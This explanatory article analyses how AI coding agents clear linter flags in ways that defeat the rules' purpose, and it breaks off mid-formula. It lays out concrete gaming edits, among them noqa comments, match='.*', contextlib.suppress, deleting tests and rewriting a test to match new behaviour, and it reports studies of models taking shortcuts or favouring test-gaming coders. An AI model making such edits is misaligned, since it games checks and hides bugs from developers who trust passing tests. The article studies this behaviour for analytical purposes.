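# How AI coding agents game rules about the shape of code

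## Rules about the shape of code, and what a test suite accepts

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code in a loop until it marks the task as done. Developers now use such agents to clear the warnings of a linter (also called a static analyzer), a program that checks source code without running it. Many linter rules are code-shape rules, which check the text or syntax of code, such as whether an error handler names the errors it catches or how many branches a function has. The shape is a proxy for something a linter cannot check, such as whether an error will reach a person who can fix it. An agent can therefore remove a warning with an edit that leaves the underlying problem in place or makes it worse.

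### The agent's loop and the linter

A developer gives the model a task in words, such as "make the linter pass". The model replies with a command, such as opening a file, changing some lines or running the tests. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads before choosing its next command. The loop ends when the model replies that it has finished. The agent learns about its edits only through this text. In a linter task, much of the text consists of flags, where each flag is one warning from a rule about one place in the code.

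Simon Willison, who maintains several widely used Python projects, ran into a typical case in July 2026. Astral had just increased the number of rules that its Python linter, Ruff, enables by default from 59 to 413, according to its release announcement, *Ruff v0.16.0*. In a piece also titled *Ruff v0.16.0*, Willison (2026) described how his automated checks began to fail as a result. On his project sqlite-utils, Ruff reported 1,618 errors and fixed all but 80 of them itself. He used OpenAI's Codex to upgrade sqlite-utils and one other project, and Anthropic's Claude Code to upgrade a third.

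One of the 80 was an error handler that caught nearly everything. Astral's *Rules*, the index of Ruff's checks, lists no automatic fix for that kind of flag, because somebody has to decide which errors the handler should catch. The flag consisted of a rule code, the message "Do not catch blind exception" and a few lines of surrounding code. That is enough to find the handler, but it doesn't show which errors the code can produce or what the rest of the project needs when one occurs. An agent has to work that out from other files or guess, although Willison thought Ruff's output provides everything an agent needs to fix the problems.

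The linter has no such information. It parses a file into a tree of syntax nodes (a handler, a function call, a return statement) and looks for patterns in the tree. These patterns can be simple. In the source code of a version from before 3.0, Pylint, another Python linter, checks whether the error class a handler names is on a list, which holds two classes by default. If it is, Pylint flags the handler unless its body directly contains a `raise` statement, which would send an error onward. A `raise` inside an `if` does not count, but one placed below a `return` does, although it can never run.

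Developers can also silence a flag with a suppression, which is a comment or setting that leaves the flagged code unchanged. Ruff 0.16 has a command-line option, `--add-ignore`, that writes such comments automatically.

### Exceptions and handlers in Python

When a line of Python fails at run time, Python raises an exception, an object whose class indicates the kind of error. Dividing by zero raises `ZeroDivisionError`, and converting the text "abc" to a whole number raises `ValueError`. If no part of the program handles the exception, the program stops and prints a traceback, a listing of the calls that led to the error. A handler lets the program carry on instead:

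```python
def read_port(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return int(f.read())
    except ValueError:
        return 8080
```

This function reads a port number from a settings file. Python runs the lines under `try` and skips the handler if they all succeed. If a line raises an exception, Python abandons the remaining `try` lines and checks whether the exception's class matches the class after `except`. If it does, the handler runs. Otherwise, the exception passes to the code that called `read_port`, and then to that code's caller. So a file that contains "abc" yields the default port 8080, while a missing file raises `FileNotFoundError`, which does not match and reaches the caller.

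Exception classes form a tree, and a handler catches the class it names and every class below it. `FileNotFoundError` is under `OSError`, which is under `Exception`, which is under `BaseException` at the root. Two classes outside `Exception` are `KeyboardInterrupt`, which Python raises when a user presses Ctrl-C, and `SystemExit`, which a program raises to end itself. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* describes `Exception` as a wildcard that catches almost everything, and advises programmers to be as specific as they can and let unexpected exceptions propagate.

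Suppose a programmer replaces `ValueError` in `read_port` with `Exception`, creating a broad exception handler. The function now returns 8080 if the file is missing, if the program has no permission to read it, or if a name inside the `try` block is misspelt, which raises a `NameError`. In each case the server starts on a port that nobody chose, and no message explains why.

### Three rules about handlers

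Ruff's rule BLE001 flags `except Exception` and `except BaseException`. Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)* warns that such handlers can catch `KeyboardInterrupt` or `SystemExit` and keep a user from exiting the program. That applies only to `except BaseException`, since `except Exception` lets both through. The page's remedy, which applies to both handlers, is to catch only the exceptions that the code in the `try` block can be expected to raise.

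Ruff exempts a broad handler that re-raises the exception or logs it with `logging.exception()`. It also exempts one that uses `logging.error()` or `logging.critical()` with the option that records the traceback, and version 0.16 extended the exemption to other logging methods. If the programmer adds a `logging.exception()` line above `return 8080`, Ruff stops flagging the handler, but the caller still receives 8080 for a missing file. The edit serves part of the rule's purpose, because an operator who reads the log can now find the error.

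Pylint's counterpart is W0718, and its stated reason fits the port example better. According to Pylint's *broad-exception-caught / W0718*, a broad handler may catch exceptions other than the expected ones, which can hide bugs and make debugging harder. The page gives the example of a program that tries to import an optional module and continues without it after any exception. A user who lacks a system library then never sees the message telling them to install it. Pylint suggests catching only `ImportError`. In the older source code described above, a `raise` in the handler exempts it but a logging call does not, so Ruff can accept a logging handler that Pylint flags.

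The third rule, E722, flags a bare `except:`, which names no exception class. Pylint's page on its version of the check, *bare-except / W0702*, says this is equivalent to `except BaseException`. Astral's *bare-except (E722)* says a bare handler makes a program hard to interrupt with Ctrl-C and can hide other problems. It lists no exemptions. For code that must catch an unknown error, it recommends `except Exception`, but its sample handler prints the exception and continues, which BLE001 flags.

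BLE001 also misses bare handlers. Its documentation once said that it covered them, until Kitaev, in *[flake8-blind-except] Fix BLE001 false-positive on raise ... from None*, corrected it. If BLE001 is the only rule enabled, deleting the word `Exception` therefore clears the flag while making the handler catch more. Ruff's default settings guard against this swap with E722, which flags bare handlers. E722 was in the old default set, and it is not among the rules that Astral's *Release Notes* (2026) removed in the preview of the larger set.

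Linters can also flag code that has no fault. The Python tutorial has an example that runs a series of tests, catches `Exception` from each, stores the exceptions in a list and raises them all together at the end, so no error is lost. The handler itself neither re-raises nor logs, so it fits the pattern that BLE001 and W0718 flag. An agent that satisfied the rule by catching a narrower class would make the program worse, because the first exception outside that class would stop the run before the remaining tests started.

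### Tests, oracles and the acceptance set

A test runs a piece of a program and checks the outcome. The part that decides between pass and fail is the test oracle. It may be an assertion, such as `assert read_port(path) == 9000`, or an expected exception. With pytest, a common testing tool for Python, the second kind looks like this:

```python
with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
    read_port("missing.txt")
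```

The test passes if the indented line raises `FileNotFoundError`, and fails if the line raises nothing or raises an exception of an unrelated class.

B017, the last of the four lint rules, concerns oracles of this kind. It flags a test that expects `Exception` or `BaseException`, whether through `pytest.raises` or through `assertRaises`, the equivalent in Python's built-in test library. Astral's *assert-raises-exception (B017)* warns that such a test can pass even if the code under test raises a `SyntaxError`. The rule comes from a plugin for an older linter. The plugin's page, PyCQA's *flake8-bugbear*, describes a worse case, in which a typo keeps the code under test from running. If the test above expected `Exception` and the call were mistyped as `read_prot("missing.txt")`, Python would raise a `NameError` and the test would pass without running `read_port`.

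An author can satisfy B017 by expecting a more specific exception class or by requiring the error message to match a pattern. In flake8-bugbear, naming the caught exception also removes the flag, as in `with self.assertRaises(Exception) as ex:`. This is presumably allowed because later lines are expected to inspect `ex`, but the rule's description does not require them to. If they don't, the test accepts the same programs as it did without the name.

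That last point needs a term. The acceptance set of a test suite is the set of all programs that the suite would pass. Suppose the suite for `read_port` has two tests: a file containing "9000" must give 9000, and a file containing "abc" must give 8080. The original function is in the acceptance set. So is the version with the broad handler, and so is a useless function that returns 9000 for the text "9000" and 8080 for everything else. Writing *T* for the suite, the acceptance set is

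*A*(*T*) = { *p* : program *p* passes every test in *T* }.

Adding a test can only shrink the set of programs a suite accepts or leave it unchanged. For example, the `FileNotFoundError` test removes the broad version of `read_port`, which returns 8080 instead of raising the exception. Replacing the expected class in such a test with one of its superclasses can only enlarge the set or leave it unchanged. If the expected class is `Exception`, a program that fails on a missing file for an unrelated reason also passes. The mistyped test excludes no version of `read_port`.

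Test intent is the behaviour that a test's writer meant to require. A test nearly always accepts some programs that don't meet that intent. Nobody who writes the "9000" test means to approve a function that recognises only that number. The test's writer assumes that whoever writes the function is trying to read port numbers.

Clearing a flag thus involves the flag count, which the linter prints, the test results, which the test runner prints, and the intent behind the rule and the tests. No command prints that intent, although comments, documentation and calling code may offer clues to it. A compliant edit is any change that clears the flag and leaves the visible tests passing. Such an edit can still go against the intent, as the logging version of `read_port` does if a missing settings file was meant to stop the server.

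An agent that edits the tests can change the acceptance set itself, while an edit to the program only swaps one member of the set for another, as long as the tests still pass. Linters check test files too, and the handler in Willison's output was in a test file. It was part of a helper that returns `True` if a database query succeeds and `False` if the query raises any exception. If an agent narrowed that handler to the wrong exception class, the helper would raise an error on a failed query instead of returning `False`. Test results could then change without any change to the program under test.

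Agents can game cyclomatic complexity and test coverage with the same kind of edit. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of branch points in a function plus one. Linters can flag any function above a chosen limit, which the sample configuration for flake8-bugbear sets at 12. Researchers also use it to build indices such as erosion, the share of a program's complexity in functions above a limit. Test coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. A line counts as covered even if no oracle checks what it did.

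### Goodhart's law and the meaning of "gaming"

In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If programmers never looked at the number of broad exception handlers in their code, a high count may be a fair sign of careless error handling. Once someone has to bring that count to zero, a zero is much weaker evidence of care.

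Here, gaming a rule means complying with it in a way that defeats its purpose. The term describes the edit, not the agent's motives. An agent that misreads the code or doesn't know a better fix may produce the same lines as one that deliberately takes a shortcut.

People do this as well. In 2023 a newcomer to Python asked a mailing list about W0719, a Pylint rule against raising plain `Exception`. The rule exists because a generic exception forces callers to write generic handlers. Kita (2023), in *Too Broad of an exception*, replied that the newcomer could ignore the linter if the code worked, or write `RuntimeException` to silence it. The reply did not address what callers would need to catch. Python's built-in class is also called `RuntimeError`, not `RuntimeException`, so copying the edit literally would have cleared the W0719 flag and replaced a useful error message with a `NameError`.

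## A worked example: six ways to clear a broad-exception flag

The function below reads a program's settings from a JSON file. If the file is not valid JSON, the function replaces the JSON library's error with a `ConfigError`, a class that the project defines so that callers have a single exception to handle:

```python
class ConfigError(Exception):
    pass

def load_config(path):
    with open(path) as f:
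        text = f.read()
    try:
        return json.loads(text)
    except json.JSONDecodeError as e:
        raise ConfigError(f"{path}, line {e.lineno}") from e
```

The project also has a test that gives the function a malformed file:

```python
def test_rejects_malformed_file():
    try:
        load_config("broken.json")
    except Exception:
        return
    pytest.fail("load_config accepted a malformed file")
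```

If `load_config` raises any `Exception`, the handler returns and the test passes. If `load_config` returns normally, `pytest.fail` on the last line makes the test fail. BLE001 flags the handler because it catches `Exception` and neither re-raises nor logs it.

The test doesn't show which exception its author expected. We assume here that it was `ConfigError`, since that is the exception callers handle. An agent could infer this from the class name and the code that calls `load_config`.

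### Six edits and four programs

An agent can clear the flag in at least six ways:

```python
# 1. Catch only the intended exception
    except ConfigError:

# 2. Catch a long tuple of exceptions
    except (ConfigError, TypeError, ValueError, OSError):

# 3. Suppress every exception and drop the failure line
    with contextlib.suppress(Exception):
        load_config("broken.json")

# 4. Silence the flag with a comment
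    except Exception:  # noqa: BLE001

# 5. Expect any exception with any message
    with pytest.raises(Exception, match=".*"):
        load_config("broken.json")

# 6. Delete the test
```

The `suppress` edit uses `contextlib.suppress`, which discards the listed exceptions and continues with the first statement after the block. In the original test, the `return` in the handler skips the failure line whenever `load_config` raises an exception. A `suppress` block has no handler to hold that `return`, so the failure line would run every time and the test would fail even on a correct program. Dropping the line makes the test pass again but removes the test oracle.

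To compare the edits, take four versions of `load_config` that differ only in the last line:

- The intended version raises `ConfigError`, as above.
- A buggy version builds the message with `path + ", line " + e.lineno`. Python cannot join text and a number this way, so it raises a `TypeError` before any `ConfigError` exists.
- A lenient version has `return {}` and treats a malformed file as an empty one.
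- The last version raises a plain `ValueError` with the intended message. Callers that catch `ConfigError` will miss it.

| Test | Raises `ConfigError` | Raises `TypeError` through a bug | Returns normally | Raises plain `ValueError` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 1. `except ConfigError` | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| 2. Long tuple | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
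| 3. `suppress(Exception)` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 4. `noqa` comment | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 5. `match=".*"` | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 6. Test deleted | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

An agent that works on the intended version sees only the first column of verdicts. All six edits clear the flag and leave the tests passing, so they are all compliant edits. A passing run looks the same for each, except that deletion lowers the number of tests by one. To see the other columns, the agent would have to create mutants by breaking `load_config` on purpose, then rerun the test.

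If the repository already contains the `TypeError` bug, the original test still passes and the bug can go unnoticed. Catching only `ConfigError` exposes the bug by making the test fail, while the other five edits leave it passing. That makes it the only edit that isn't compliant, and the agent must also repair `load_config` to get the tests passing. If the repository contains the lenient version, the original test is already failing, and only `suppress` and deletion make it pass.

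Four programs are a small sample of everything `load_config` might be. Writing *A*(*n*) for the acceptance set of this test after edit *n*, the full ordering is

*A*(1) ⊂ *A*(2) ⊂ *A*(original) = *A*(4) = *A*(5) ⊂ *A*(3) ⊂ *A*(6).

The tuple matches the original on all four programs, but it rejects a version that raises `KeyError`, which the original accepts. The `suppress` test rejects a version that calls `sys.exit()` on a malformed file, because `SystemExit` is not under `Exception`. If the test is deleted, nothing rejects that version. The `noqa` comment doesn't change how the code runs, and `match=".*"` accepts exactly the exceptions the original handler caught.

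The broad versions can also pass when the test's data file is missing, even if `load_config` has no bugs. If somebody renames `broken.json`, `load_config` raises `FileNotFoundError`, and the original test passes without reading any malformed JSON. The tuple has the same problem because it includes `OSError`. With `except ConfigError`, the test fails and the traceback shows which file is missing.

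### What the rules leave open

To fix a BLE001 flag, Astral recommends catching only the exceptions that a programmer expects from the `try` block. The tuple fits that description as well as `ConfigError` does, because Astral doesn't limit how many classes a handler may name or explain how to decide which ones to expect. Ruff only looks for `Exception` and `BaseException`. Before the change in Ruff's *[flake8-blind-except] Change BLE001 to correctly parse exception tuples*, it missed even those inside a tuple, so `except (ValueError, Exception)` raised no flag. A tuple of every built-in class directly below `Exception` would catch nearly as much as `Exception` and still satisfy the rule.

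Some projects have stricter written rules. Ubuntu's guide *Handling exceptions* tells developers of the Launchpad code-hosting service never to catch `AssertionError`, `NameError` or `TypeError`, and to catch `ValueError` only when converting a value with a built-in function such as `int()`. The tuple breaks both rules, but BLE001 checks for neither, so a reviewer would have to notice the violations.

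BLE001 doesn't flag the `suppress` edit because the rule covers `except` clauses and the new test has none. Two other Ruff rules flag handlers whose body is only `pass`, but they give conflicting advice. Astral's *try-except-pass (S110)* warns that this can hide errors, security vulnerabilities or malicious activity, and recommends logging the exception. Astral's *suppressible-exception (SIM105)* recommends `contextlib.suppress` because it is shorter and makes the intent plain, and Ruff can sometimes make that edit automatically.

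The SIM105 example suppresses only `ZeroDivisionError`, but the advice also applies to broad classes. Applying it to `except Exception: pass` leaves no `except` clause for any of the three rules to flag, and the program still discards every error. iritkatriel, in *[3.10] bpo-44279*, reworded part of the Python documentation for `suppress`, which reserves it for "very specific errors", but none of the three rules checks whether the suppressed class is that specific.

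Astral's *The Ruff Linter* offers suppressions, including the `noqa` comment, for false positives and "permissible violations", and leaves the programmer to decide what is permissible. In its preview of rule categories, Astral advises fixing flags for code that is outright wrong instead of silencing them, and is less strict about the other categories. That advice depends on the rule, not on the particular exception handler. A `noqa` comment doesn't have to give a reason or name a rule. A bare `# noqa` silences every flag on its line, including any that a later edit might cause.

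Ruff has a limited check for suppressions. Astral's *unused-noqa (RUF100)* describes a rule that flags a `noqa` comment when it no longer matches any violation. The comment on the `load_config` test passes this check as long as the handler stays broad.

Several checks nearly catch `match=".*"`. pytest searches the exception's text for the pattern, and `.*` matches every message, even an empty one, so the test is equivalent to a plain `pytest.raises(Exception)`, which B017 flags. pytest's documentation warns against that form because it can hide a bug that a refactoring introduces, such as the `TypeError` in the example. Adding a `match` pattern satisfies B017, and Astral sets no condition on the pattern's contents.

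If the pattern is empty (`match=""`), pytest warns that it will always match. Astral's *pytest-raises-too-broad (PT011)*, which requires a `match` argument for certain exceptions, also flags an empty string. Neither check covers `.*`, which is just as permissive. Astral's *pytest-raises-ambiguous-pattern (RUF043)* flags `.*`, but only because it contains special characters that are not escaped and has no `r` prefix. Writing `r".*"` clears that flag without changing what the test accepts. Escaping the characters would make the test look for a literal full stop and asterisk, so it would fail on the correct program.

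A more meaningful pattern helps only partly. With `match="line"`, the test rejects the `TypeError` version because its message does not contain "line". It still accepts the plain `ValueError`, which has the right message but the wrong class, and the class determines whether callers can catch it.

Ruff's pages on these rules do not cover deleting the test. A linter reads only the current files, so it cannot flag a deleted test. In a code review, deletion may be easier to spot than the `suppress` edit, which keeps the test's name and still runs `load_config`. The `suppress` edit leaves the number of passing tests and the coverage unchanged, although the test now checks almost nothing.

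### Narrowing a handler in production code

BLE001 also flags broad handlers in production code, the code that users run, where narrowing can change what the program does. This function starts a server and falls back on default settings:

```python
def start_server(path):
    try:
        config = load_config(path)
    except Exception:
        config = DEFAULTS
    return Server(config)
```

Suppose the tests cover a valid file and a malformed one. An agent replaces `Exception` with `ConfigError`, the flag disappears and both tests pass. But `load_config` can raise other exceptions its code never mentions. `open` can raise `FileNotFoundError` or `PermissionError`, and `f.read()` raises `UnicodeDecodeError` if the file contains invalid text. The old handler caught all of these and used the default settings. The new one doesn't catch them, so a fresh installation without a settings file no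 longer starts.

That may be a fault, depending on the program. The operator of a public server might prefer a crash to settings that nobody chose, while a desktop program should probably start without a settings file. The tests cannot show whether it is a fault because none of them triggers these errors.

A narrow handler also depends on other code continuing to raise the same exceptions. Astral gives an example in its description of Ruff's automatic fixes, one of which replaces `list(...)[0]` with the faster `next(iter(...))`. On an empty collection, the old code raises `IndexError` and the new code raises `StopIteration`. A handler for `Exception` catches both, but one that an agent has narrowed to `IndexError` misses `StopIteration`. Astral labels the fix unsafe for this reason, and Ruff applies unsafe fixes only on request. Willison requested them when he ran Ruff on sqlite-utils.

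The tests can also change along with the program. Suppose the suite has a third test:

```python
def test_missing_file_gives_defaults():
    assert start_server("missing.json").config == DEFAULTS
```

With the narrowed handler, this test fails with a `FileNotFoundError`. The agent could add `FileNotFoundError` to the handler, which would restore the old behaviour for missing files. It could also change the test to match the new behaviour:

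```python
def test_missing_file():
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
        start_server("missing.json")
```

No program can pass both the old test and the new one, because it would have to return a server and raise an exception for the same missing file. The edit reverses the requirement, and the suite passes again. B017 does not flag the new test because it names a specific exception. A reviewer who looks only at style would see a narrower handler and a precise test, and might take both for improvements.

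As with `read_port`, an agent can instead log the exception and keep the fallback. Since the change in Ruff's *[flake8-blind-except] Allow more logging methods (BLE001)*, even `logging.debug` satisfies the rule if the call includes the traceback. But Python discards debug messages by default, so no operator will see the message unless somebody changes the logging settings.

### Failures that a broad handler hides from the tests

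Narrowing a production handler can also expose a bug that a test should have caught all along. When an `assert` fails, Python raises `AssertionError`, which is under `Exception`. If that happens inside a function that the program calls, a broad handler in the program can catch the test's own failure:

```python
def notify(send_mail, changed):
    try:
        send_mail("Settings changed")
    except Exception:
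        pass

def test_no_mail_without_changes():
    def unwanted_mail(text):
        raise AssertionError("sent a mail")
    notify(unwanted_mail, changed=False)
```

`unwanted_mail` is a test double, a stand-in that a test passes to the program in place of the real function. Because of a bug, `notify` ignores `changed` and always sends the mail, so the test double raises `AssertionError`. The handler in `notify` discards that error and the test passes. If an agent narrows the handler to `smtplib.SMTPException`, the class for mail errors, the `AssertionError` reaches pytest and the test fails.

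Nobody edited the test, so its acceptance set has not changed. The program with the broad handler was inside that set, and the narrowed program is outside it, though both are equally faulty. In practice the test has become stricter, because it can now detect unwanted mail. But from the agent's side, an edit meant to satisfy a linter has broken a passing test. Adding `AssertionError` to the handler would make the test pass again without a BLE001 flag, but the bug would remain.

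In *OutcomeException should not be a subclass of Exception*, pytest user thiefmaster (2014) reported the same problem with `pytest.fail`. In his example, a test replaces the connection function of Python's mail library with one that always fails, so that any unexpected mail stops the test. Applications often wrap such calls in a broad handler, because failing to send an unimportant mail should not crash the program. At the time, `pytest.fail` raised a subclass of `Exception`, so the application's handler caught it and the test passed.

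In current versions of pytest, `pytest.fail` raises an exception that inherits from `BaseException` but not from `Exception`, so `except Exception` doesn't catch it. `except Exception` does catch a failed `assert`, as well as the `AssertionError` raised by `self.fail` in Python's built-in test library. A bare `except:` catches all of them. In a project without E722, an agent that clears BLE001 by deleting the word `Exception` would therefore also hide `pytest.fail` failures, which pytest's developers made harder to catch.

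This difference also matters for the `suppress` edit to the `load_config` test. Suppose the agent moves the failure line into the `suppress` block, after the call, instead of dropping it. If the line is `pytest.fail(...)`, the exception escapes the block and the lenient program still fails the test. If the line is `raise AssertionError(...)`, the block suppresses the exception and all four programs pass.

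### When the broad handler is right

Not all linters flag the same handlers as BLE001. CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, has a rule called *Except block handles ‘BaseException’*. It flags only handlers that catch `KeyboardInterrupt` and `SystemExit` along with ordinary errors, so it doesn't flag `except Exception`.

Several guides also allow code to catch everything in some situations. Pylint's *bare-except* page accepts a bare `except:` if the handler prints or logs the traceback, or if it cleans up and then lets the exception continue. Ubuntu's guide has a similar rule for `except Exception`, and lets infrastructure code break its rules in a few cases if a special comment marks the code. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, repeats an exemption from a Java coding standard that lets a program suppress errors while closing files or network connections, if those errors don't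 affect what it does afterwards.

BLE001 recognises a handler that re-raises or logs, so it accepts much of this code. It has no exemption for a program that reports errors in some other way, which often happens at a process boundary, where one program hands its result to another. Suppose a deployment tool runs this check before each release and reads one line of JSON from its output:

```python
def main():
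    try:
        reply = {"ok": check(sys.stdin.read())}
    except Exception as e:
        reply = {"ok": False, "error": repr(e)}
    print(json.dumps(reply))
```

The handler turns every ordinary error into a reply that blocks the release. BLE001 flags the handler because it puts the error in the reply instead of logging it. If an agent narrows the handler to `ConfigError`, a `TypeError` inside `check` ends the process before it prints anything. A deployment tool that treats a missing reply as "no objection" would then go ahead with the release, even though the check never finished.

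jbaruch, in *jbaruch/coding-policy*, a set of written rules for AI coding agents, makes an exception for this situation. Agents must normally catch specific exceptions and let unexpected ones continue. At the outermost boundary of a process, they may write `except Exception` if the calling program would otherwise overlook the failure. `BaseException` remains off limits, so that a user can still stop the process.

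The policy also requires a `noqa` comment on the `except` line if a linter flags it, and a second comment above. The second comment must explain how the caller would miss the failure, what the handler outputs and why letting the exception through would break the arrangement between the two programs. That explanation lets a reviewer check whether the handler needs to be broad. Ruff accepts the `noqa` comment in `main` with or without the explanation, as it did in the `load_config` test.

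## Why an agent may settle on the cheapest edit that complies

The explanation that jbaruch's policy calls for is extra work that no check rewards. The same is true of much of the work needed to serve a rule's purpose, which suggests a simple reason agents might game rules.

An agent clearing BLE001 flags has to satisfy the linter and the visible tests, neither of which checks intent. Many edits satisfy both, as the `load_config` test showed. An edit that serves the intent usually takes more work, because the agent has to open the called function, find out which exceptions it raises and decide which matter to the caller. If the agent's training or instructions favour finishing sooner, they will also favour edits that ignore the intent.

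The argument leaves open how an agent chooses an edit. The agent might compare several edits and take the one that takes the least work, or it might try edits one after another and stop as soon as the checks pass. Each possibility leads to a small model, and the two make different predictions.

### Picking the cheapest edit

Let *c*(*e*) be the cost of finding, writing and checking an edit *e*, measured for example in tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Let *F*(*e*) be the number of flags left after the edit, and let *T*(*e*) be 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise. An agent that minimises cost solves this problem:

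minimise *c*(*e*) subject to *F*(*e*) = 0 and *T*(*e*) = 1.

If an agent chooses the edit that complies with a rule for the least work, it ignores the rule's intent. It makes the intended edit only if no edit that complies without serving that intent takes less work.

For the `load_config` test, the agent can write the `noqa` comment after reading only the flag. To catch just `ConfigError`, it must first learn that `load_config` raises that class. The extra work is in the reading, since `except ConfigError:` is shorter than the line with the comment. If the agent has already opened the file for another reason, the intended edit may take the least work.

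### Stopping at the first compliant edit

Now suppose that the agent doesn't compare edits. Each try produces an intended, compliant edit with probability *q* and an empty, compliant edit with probability *r*. Otherwise the checks fail and the agent tries again. The chance that it finishes with an intended edit on try *n* is (1 − *q* − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹*q*. Adding this up over all tries gives

*q* / (*q* + *r*).

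With *q* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.2, the result is 0.6, so 60% of accepted edits are intended ones whether the agent gets one try or three. Three tries clear the flag 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single try. More retries therefore clear more flags, but they don't make a cleared flag a better sign that the edit served its purpose.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same process with whole programs. They had language models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and ran a larger set of tests on the solutions that passed the standard ones. More sampling could not reduce a model's chance of producing a wrong program that passed the standard tests, so accuracy had a ceiling no matter how many solutions the model wrote. Weaker models had more wrong programs among those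 that passed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between accuracy and false passes on three sets of programming tasks.

The share of wrong programs also rose with the number of tries. The models solved the easy problems early, so the later passes came mostly from hard problems, where false passes were more common. The same would happen with flags of mixed difficulty. Suppose half of a project's flags are easy (*q* = 0.6, *r* = 0.1) and half are hard (*q* = 0.05, *r* = 0.15):

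| Try | Flags cleared by an intended edit | Flags cleared by an empty edit | Intended share of edits accepted on this try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 12.5% | 72% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 7.5% | 59% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 5.3% | 45% |

If an empty edit does as much harm as an intended edit does good, the third try does more harm than good on average. Stroebl and colleagues found similar limits in their data. When they set the harm of a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they examined.

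Their setting assumes that the tests never reject a correct program, but a lint task has no such guarantee. For example, with the `TypeError` bug in `load_config`, *q* shrinks to the chance that the agent narrows the handler and fixes the bug in the same try. If *q* falls to 0.05 and *r* stays at 0.2, 20% of accepted edits are intended.

The formula also treats the tries as independent, although an agent reads the output of its failed tries. A traceback may raise *q* by showing the agent which exception it missed. Repeated failures may also raise *r* by making the agent more likely to use a suppression.

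### Where the two models disagree

If a project forbids `noqa` comments, an agent that minimises effort moves on to the next easiest edit that complies. That may be `match=".*"`, in which case the share of intended edits stays at zero. Under the stopping model, the ban reduces *r*. If suppressions made up half of *r*, it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the intended share rises from 60% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

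Repeated runs would also tell the models apart. Given the same flag twenty times, an effort-minimising agent would make the same edit each time unless the effort involved changed, while the stopping model predicts a mix of edits. Making the called function harder to understand would lower *q* in the stopping model, so empty edits would become more common, but it wouldn't affect an effort-minimising agent that already prefers the comment.

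In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that coding models typically began with an honest attempt and searched the repository's history for the finished fix only once that attempt stalled. The simplest least-effort model instead predicts that an agent takes a shortcut immediately. Gui tested the models on 20 difficult tasks from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg and LLVM, in a sandbox with no network access and no later commits in the repositories. More models tended to search for the fix on harder problems.

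This is evidence against the idea that agents try the easiest option first, but an explanation based on effort can partly account for it. Honest work may take the least effort when a problem is easy, and an agent often finds out that a problem is hard only by working on it. The shortcut was also a search for somebody else's answer, which can take many commands, rather than an edit. The models could not have edited a test or added a suppression, because the sandbox was read-only.

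*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that saving effort explains everything. In its experiments, an orchestrator (a model that assigns tasks to other models) chose among four coders after seeing their earlier submissions and a leaky record of which ones passed. Several orchestrators more often chose a coder that gamed its tests than a matched coder that did not. The preference remained when the experimenters withheld each coder's size and compute use. Selection can therefore favour gaming even when the selector has no information about what it would save.

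### Goodhart's law applied to the exception rule

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can make it diverge from the goal. For BLE001, the measure is a low flag count and the goal is for errors to reach someone who can fix them.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. A company that ranks its programs by flag count would have this problem, since some programs score well only because they contain few handlers of any kind. The top-ranked program will tend to be less carefully written than its score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed noise does little harm,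 but if extreme errors are common enough, the goal can fall as the measure rises among the top scores. That result applies only loosely to a flag count, which cannot go below zero. Regressional Goodhart also concerns a choice among existing programs, so it doesn't explain why an agent's edit would make a program worse.

The extremal variant arises when optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A demand for zero flags can have this effect. The first broad handlers a team removes may well be careless, but the last ones are more likely to be deliberate, like the one that turned every error into a reply that blocked a release. Removing that handler reduces the number of flags but makes the program less safe.

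The causal variant of Goodhart's law covers interventions that break the link between measure and goal. One subtype, metric manipulation, closely fits most of the empty edits. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything. Similarly, adding a `noqa` comment or `match=".*"` lowers the number of flags without improving the code.

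In the adversarial variant, the collapse comes from an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who set the measure. One form requires the agent to exploit the measure in pursuit of its own goal, and clearing a flag with little effort is no sign of that. Another form is the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Here the incentive itself gives the agent a reason to raise the measure. This fits an agent told to make the linter pass and requires no hostility. The cobra effect also works through metric manipulation, so the two descriptions of a `noqa` comment are compatible. They differ in whether they treat the agent as the developer's tool or as a separate actor.

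*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models trained against a learned scoring model. It describes adversarial Goodhart as active manipulation of the proxy and judged the models of its time too weak for that. A linter is much easier to manipulate than a learned scorer because it has a documented comment that turns off its warnings.

### What formal results prove about proxies

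Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions. A policy is a rule for choosing those actions, possibly at random. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy improves one and worsens the other. Writing *J*₁ and *J*₂ for a policy's expected total under each reward, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

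*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

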